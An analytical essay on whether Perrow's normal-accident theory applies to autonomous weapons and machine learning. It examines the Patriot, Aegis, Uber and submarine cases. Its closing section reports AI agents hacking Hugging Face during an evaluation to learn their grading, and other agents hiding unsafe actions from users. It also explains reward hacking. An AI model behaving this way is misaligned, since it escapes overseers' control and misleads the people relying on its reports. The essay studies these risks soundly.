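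Borrie also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. This bias has contributed to accidents in aviation and medicine, and time pressure makes it worse. Stanislav Petrov is memorable partly because he resisted it in 1983, when he disbelieved his warning system. In his 2019 chapter, Borrie asks whether people who have grown up with reliable devices would be as sceptical as Petrov.

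Borrie also objects on moral grounds that operators held responsible for a machine they cannot reasonably understand or control become what the UNIDIR report calls "designated scapegoats". Punishing them would also do little to prevent another accident, because the next operator would use the same machine.

Scharre has more confidence in human supervisors. He accepts that they often notice a failure only after it has done some damage, but says they can then stop the weapon from doing more. His example is C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its software tracks incoming rounds and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a person makes a final check before the system fires at each target. In Perrow's terms, this check adds some slack between one shot and the next.

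Human supervision requires time. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons in 2016 that could fire without waiting for human approval, because a large missile attack might overwhelm the operators. Scharre compares this with chess, where at the time a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but only if the person had long enough to think. He and Borrie disagree less than they first appear to, since Borrie says only that human supervision is insufficient by itself. A supervisor who cannot prevent the first mistaken attack may still be able to stop the ones that follow.

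### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot air defence system provides a test of these ideas. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Scharre, whose report Borrie commented on before publication, presents both incidents as normal accidents.

In late March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft should have corrected the error but failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. An Army investigation later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

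Three failures combined, as Perrow's theory requires, but better management could have prevented some of them. The identification system had performed badly in many exercises. According to *Machine Failing*, testers had also found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but the Army had not corrected the fault or covered it in training.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, is closer to a true system accident. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. One battery then falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of radar interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The missile hit an American F/A-18, for reasons that investigators still could not explain when Scharre wrote.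 The precaution of keeping batteries on standby meant that an order to get ready could cause one to fire.

Scharre counts two mistaken shots in 11 engagements, a rate of 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12, because it includes an American F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto him. The rate is much lower when measured against the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over an area with 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for an enemy. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 mistakes in a million encounters.

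Human operators failed to prevent either shootdown, but they halted the system afterwards. Scharre fears that a fully autonomous version would have kept firing. He adds that identical weapons share the same flaws, so many could fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

### The submarine record

The strongest military evidence for high reliability comes from American submarines. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that controls design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre took these figures from an admiral's testimony to Congress.

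This is a striking improvement in a complex and dangerous technology, and the organisation probably deserves much of the credit. But the figures count lost submarines, not harm to other people, which is the main concern with autonomous weapons. In 2001, the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship near Hawaii and killed nine people on board. The submarine's sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain's actions, although their jobs required it. The newsletter of an American patient safety foundation, APSF (2003), used the case to show that a culture of reliability can disappear within hours.

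Scharre doubts that the SUBSAFE model would carry over. Submariners are a small and unusual community, and other parts of the American armed forces do not necessarily share their habits. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thinks it is effectively impossible to hold every country and military unit with autonomous weapons to the same standard, and that some of these countries may care little about safety. War would also leave commanders less time to think, especially if the enemy had autonomous weapons too.

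Armed forces may also be less careful with autonomous weapons because they seem less dangerous than nuclear ones. The US Air Force has been careless even with nuclear weapons. In 2007, one of its bombers carried six of them between bases without the crew knowing, and the weapons remained unsecured until the next day.

These are good reasons to expect accidents somewhere in the world, but a careful navy might still be able to operate one well-understood autonomous weapon safely for decades. High-reliability theory may therefore be right about the best organisations but offer little reassurance about the rest.

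### Software built without its users

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers another explanation in *Machine Failing*. He argues that many military software accidents begin years before the software reaches a battlefield. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors agree the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the product in that order. Users often first comment during testing, when changes are expensive. As a result, displays can be confusing, developers miss dangers users would have pointed out, and known faults remain because it is too late to fix them.

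Borrie's most detailed case concerns Aegis, a system that American warships use to track and attack aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending towards them. Their display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to compare successive altitude readings themselves during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had asked for such an indicator in the 1970s. By his account, the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

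The older theories explain part of this disaster too. The crew had little experience of using Aegis under pressure, and *Newsweek* reported that one senior officer used his screen for sticky notes. Aegis may also have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to an American plane that was landing on a carrier, which would support Perrow's theory. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have been told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the American plane.

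Ding replies that the software should have warned the crew about the change. But after any accident, an investigator can name a warning that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether anyone had identified the danger beforehand. Jaffe's indicator passes this test because he had asked for it more than ten years earlier. Ding cites no one who had raised the track-number problem before the accident.

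His explanation fits the loss of the Tornado better than the loss of the F/A-18, as he largely accepts. It also fits the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new touch-screen controls let different stations take over the steering and engines, which confused the crew about who controlled what. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use machines. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

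For contrast, Ding describes the software that the US Air Force used to schedule evacuation flights from Kabul in August 2021. A team called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team worked with those users to make several repairs within 12 hours. The airlift evacuated more than 120,000 people.

Ding's cases show that some failures that seem to result from unavoidable complexity were faults that users or engineers had already reported. They do not establish that waterfall development causes accidents. Ding compares three accidents with one success, all American, and the success was a planning tool used in a single 17-day operation. He acknowledges that rapid updates may be unsuitable for systems such as nuclear command. The waterfall method was also standard, so contractors presumably used it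 for many weapons that had no serious accidents.

This weakens the claim that such accidents are inevitable, and gives armed forces something practical to do before they field a weapon. It would help most with weapons whose operators can watch them work. When a weapon attacks out of contact, its operators may see only the result and will have much less to tell the developers about what went wrong.

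## How well accident theory fits machine learning

Feedback from users helps only if developers can find the cause of a fault and correct it. That is harder with machine learning, in which developers train a statistical model on examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. In the 2016 UNIDIR report, Borrie argues that autonomous weapons will probably need machine learning because fixed rules cannot cope with everything they will meet. He also thinks that it makes hidden interactions more dangerous, for five reasons:

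1. Neural networks and similar learning systems are opaque.
2. Nobody can formally prove how they will behave.
3. They are stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in what they do.
4. Methods for interpreting what they have learned are crude.
5. They tend to be tightly coupled.

### Opacity, proof and chance

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers, called parameters, used in those calculations. Engineers can read every parameter and still not know why the network mistook a truck for a tank. This is at least as true now as in 2016, since the largest networks have grown to a trillion parameters or more. Borrie noted that people commonly assumed designers could always inspect a system's code and correct it. He was right to doubt that this was a strong safeguard, because reading a network's code reveals little about what it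 has learned.

Interpretability has improved a good deal. Researchers can now find patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to particular concepts, and can change the model's answers by strengthening or suppressing those patterns. This can help explain an output after the fact, but it does not yet let engineers fully predict what a large network will do in a new situation, as they would want to before putting one in a weapon.

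The claim about formal proof now needs qualifying. A formal proof shows mathematically that software meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved several properties of small networks built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 artificial neurons. They could state the requirements exactly because the inputs were quantities such as distance, direction and speed. No one can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show an ambulance. Researchers can prove that small changes to a given picture will not alter a network's answer, but this is far from proving that the network will recognise every ambulance.

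Developers therefore depend on testing. By 2016, Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on public roads, and the company still wanted much more testing before selling them. Borrie found it hard to imagine comparable testing for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Progress on proofs has not removed this difficulty, because armed forces cannot test such a weapon against real enemies among real civilians before deploying it.

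Borrie's point about chance confuses randomness with surprise. Training usually involves chance, so two training runs can produce different networks. But once trained, a typical image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. Language models often generate text partly at random, so Borrie's point fits many of today's systems better than it fitted those of 2016.

Software with no randomness can also surprise its users when conditions differ from those its developers expected. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the Patriot's software had grown during long continuous operation. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists had already written a correction, but they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting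 it.

### Opacity is not lack of slack

An opaque neural network has something like what Perrow calls interactive complexity, because its operators cannot see or quickly understand its inner workings. The cause is different, however, because nobody chose what the individual parts of the network would do. Engineers at Three Mile Island understood each pump and valve, and the operators were confused by how the parts interacted. Investigators could reconstruct that accident almost second by second, but they may find a neural network's behaviour hard to explain even afterwards.

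The argument for tight coupling is much weaker. Borrie's evidence is that many applications rely on a single network that is largely opaque once trained, but an opaque process can still leave people plenty of time to intervene. According to PSNet, a US government patient safety website, many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

Suppose a clinic uses a neural network to mark suspicious X-rays, which a radiologist reviews the next morning, and a navy puts a similar network in a missile that has three seconds to choose a target. The two networks are equally opaque, but only the missile lacks slack. The amount of slack depends on how people use the network, and armed forces have some choice about that. Borrie could reply that inside any network, each layer passes its results straight to the next with no buffer, but the same is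 true of the circuits in a pocket calculator, and nobody expects system accidents from those.

Matthijs Maas, then a legal scholar at Copenhagen University, extended Borrie's argument to AI in general in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He cites the UNIDIR report when discussing opacity, proof and randomness. He adds that opacity makes it harder to learn from near misses, because operators may not know what an AI near miss looks like. Sagan could study the false alarms of the Cold War because people had noticed them. Some AI systems may give few such warnings before a serious accident.

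Maas says regulators should consider normal accidents in AI "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability", which is too strong given his own exceptions. Software that recommends prison sentences may be biased, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for someone to spot errors. In health care and transport, everyone involved wants safe operation and has a reason to share lessons. Neither exception covers combat, where speed is an advantage and the enemy wants the system to fail. His argument is therefore strongest for the military uses that concern Borrie.

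Maas also has more to offer on prevention, because developers can change an AI system more easily than a nuclear plant. He suggests that regulators look for ways to do the following:

- loosen the coupling or reduce the opacity of AI systems;
- limit a system's speed or autonomy outside the environment it was built for;
- encourage organisations to share incident reports;
- promote a variety of designs, so that one flaw does not disable every system at once.

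Borrie describes these ideas as largely speculative. He does not discuss a drawback of variety, which is that differently designed systems may interact less predictably. Limits on speed and autonomy are easier to defend, because they add slack even if no one can explain what the network has learned.

### Reward hacking and distributional shift

Borrie took a list of learning errors from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which illustrates each error with an imaginary cleaning robot. The two most relevant here are reward hacking and distributional shift. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. A robot that learned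 to clean factory floors might be dangerous in an office.

Borrie's example of distributional shift is a weapon that moves from an area where it may attack any unidentified moving vehicle to one where it may not, because an ambulance or a bus full of civilians is present. His example of reward hacking is a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about a network trained to recognise tanks in photographs. It learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the weather differed between the photographs with tanks and those without.

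The tank story is another case of distributional shift, as Borrie partly acknowledges in a footnote. The network learned a shortcut that worked on the training pictures but would fail once the weather no longer matched. The classification matters because distributional shift and a faulty reward need different remedies. Training on photographs of tanks in all weathers would remove the shortcut. More practice would not fix the robot that switches off its vision, because the reward is wrong and the robot would only get better at exploiting it.

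Either error can happen without a system accident. If a weapon fires on an ambulance because its training data included no ambulances, a single design fault explains the deaths. This is closest to what Perrow calls a component failure accident, although no part broke. Developers can reduce the danger with more varied data, tests on unfamiliar scenes and a rule that the weapon must hold its fire when an image looks unlike anything in its training. Commanders can also keep it away from roads that ambulances use.

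A small change to the story makes it a system accident. Suppose the network does recognise the vehicle as unfamiliar and asks the operator what to do, but jamming blocks the message. Engineers had added a timer so that the weapon would not circle until its fuel ran out, and when the timer runs out, the weapon acts on its best guess. Training the network on more pictures of ambulances would help, but the next unfamiliar vehicle would expose the same flaw. Preventing that requires changing how the parts work together, for example by making the weapon abandon its attack when the timer runs out.

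Most of Borrie's examples of learning errors are of the simpler kind. He can still argue that some of these errors are unavoidable, because nobody can list every scene that a weapon might encounter. This is a good second argument for his conclusion, and it does not depend on Perrow's theory, because it would hold even for a simple weapon with plenty of slack.

### Objections from Hopkins and Leveson

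Perrow's theory also has critics outside the AI debate. They often complain that nobody has a scale for complexity or coupling, so an analyst can always decide after an accident that the system had too much of both. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calls the concepts ill-defined and says the theory covers very few accidents and is of little use for policy. He adds that attempts to improve it with ideas about power and group interests have replaced it with a different theory. This last criticism applies to Borrie, who relies on Sagan's version as much as on Perrow's.

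In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) disputes even the theory's best example. He argues that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. He thinks Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that blaming management does this equally well.

Perrow's defenders can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Rare accidents still matter if they are catastrophic. The theory can also make comparisons without an exact scale. If it is right, the same targeting software should cause fewer serious accidents when operators have ten minutes to check each target than when they have ten seconds. Hopkins's account of Three Mile Island is harder to answer, because Perrow conceded that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

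Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues raise a more basic objection, that both Perrow and the high-reliability theorists confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does not cause harm. A gun that fires every time an object matches its target profile is reliable, but it is unsafe if airliners match the profile. A jam would make the gun less reliable but could prevent it from shooting down an airliner.

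Leveson told an audience of engineers that "increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," according to the trade magazine Control. She proposes treating safety as a problem of control. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) likewise calls for a systems approach in place of the two older theories. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that grew out of this work, analysts start from the harm they want to prevent and list the commands that could lead to it. They then ask whether each command would be dangerous if it were given, not given, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. For example, an order to abort an attack is useless if it arrives after the missile can no longer turn away.

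*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same thinking to AI and criticises developers who treat better performance as safety. A targeting network that makes half as many mistakes is more reliable, but its safety also depends on what happens after each mistake. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's theory to separate risks that develop in a straight line from those that arise through interactions. It recommends traditional risk management for the first kind and methods such as Leveson's for the second.

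Leveson's approach has a practical advantage for autonomous weapons because a separate device can stop a weapon from firing outside a fixed area without anyone having to understand the weapon's opaque network. But analysts still have to think of the dangerous commands in advance, and controls can cause accidents themselves, just as backups can.

### The Uber crash

One such control contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Carl Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, summarises what federal investigators found:

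| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car detected Herzberg, but its software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | The software classed her as "other", treated her as stationary and steered very slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classed her as a bicycle and identified an emergency, but waited one second in case of a false alarm |
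| 0.2 seconds before | The wait ended and an alarm sounded for the operator |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

Each time the software changed its classification, it could no longer use the record of Herzberg's earlier movement to predict her path. Uber had added the one-second wait to reduce unnecessary hard braking. It had also set the software not to brake hard once a crash was imminent, because the company expected the operator to step in. The car's own Volvo emergency brakes were off. The operator had looked away from the road 23 times in the last three minutes, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car.

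Macrae, who works at Nottingham University Business School, analysed 48 documents: 18 from the federal investigation, seven that Uber published and 23 press reports. He labelled every relevant factor in them, then compared and grouped the labels until they accounted for all the patterns he had found. This gave him five sources of risk:

- **Structural:** how the parts of the system, including people, depend on and affect each other.
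- **Organisational:** how people supervise and manage the work.
- **Technological:** what the machine can and cannot do.
- **Epistemic:** what people know about the system and what they overlook.
- **Cultural:** the values and habits of those involved.

The structural category draws on Perrow, and the crash looks like a system accident because several weaknesses combined within six seconds. But much of it was avoidable. Uber had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager for its tests, and five months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its operators regularly met pedestrians who crossed outside marked crossings, yet the software made no allowance for them. Staff who saw a danger could not halt the tests, whereas the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can stop flight operations. Perrow did not count the *Challenger* disaster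 as a system accident, and he would probably have excluded this crash by the same standard.

The crash also suggests that Borrie put too much weight on opacity. The system first made errors in recognising Herzberg, but design choices that engineers could examine turned those errors into a collision. A weapon with a fully understood network could still kill someone this way if its developers handled the network's mistakes badly.

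Macrae calls his framework provisional because it rests on one accident. He did not compare Uber with companies that tested similar cars without killing anyone, so his study cannot show which of the five sources mattered most.

### AI agents

Newer evidence comes from AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes in teams. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) still described data on their real-world failures as scarce. *The CASE Framework* (2026) covered 62 incidents: 35 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' own reviews and researchers' disclosures, and one from a risk repository at MIT. It recorded the layer of the system where the main failure in each incident occurred, and any other layers involved. In 51 of the 62 incidents (82 per cent), more than one layer was involved.

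This is the broadest evidence so far that agent failures spread across a system, but it does not yet support Perrow's theory. Several layers can fail because one layer's failure causes the rest, as in a dam. The sample also includes only published incidents, and simple faults may attract less attention than complicated ones.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a laboratory study, divided the work of cooperating agents into four stages and recorded which stages failed in unsuccessful runs. In 67 per cent of these runs, two or more stages failed. One of the later stages never failed alone, which suggests that earlier errors were causing the later ones. Such a chain is closer to a component failure accident than to an accident caused by unplanned interactions, and more reliable individual agents should make it rarer.

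Hidden interactions are easier to see in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which tested how agents respond to harmless errors in their surroundings. Some agents took unsafe actions to finish their tasks, although nobody had attacked or misled them, and a few of these actions did as much harm as a successful attack. Half of the unsafe behaviour went unreported to the user, so an operator who relied on the agent's account would often not have known about it.

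Teams of agents can also have common-mode failures. Agents built on the same model tend to share its blind spots, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so they are less likely to catch one another's mistakes. Testing each agent separately would not reveal these shared blind spots, or the feedback loops described in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). In those loops, each model's decision becomes an input for others, much as the trading programs reacted to one another's trades in the 2010 flash crash.

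The most prominent incident became public in July 2026. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how they were being graded. This resembles reward hacking, since the agents pursued a good grade by means their developers had not intended.

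*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first computer emergency response team. It argues that society should accept some accidents and learn from them. This is sensible when people can survive an accident and repair the damage, but it is poor advice for a weapon whose first serious accident might start a war.

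The label itself is doubtful. One OpenAI executive described the agents as having operated "undetected for weeks", so people had time to intervene but did not know they needed to. That is a problem of hidden interactions, with little sign of tight coupling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI system requires an account of the relevant interactions. For a weapon, investigators would have to establish which parts affected which, how quickly, and who could have interrupted them.

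They would need detailed records to do so. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tracing each incident to the system's design, the circumstances in which it operated and the agent's own errors of observation, understanding, decision or action. But the existing databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Armed forces have even stronger reasons than companies to keep such records secret.
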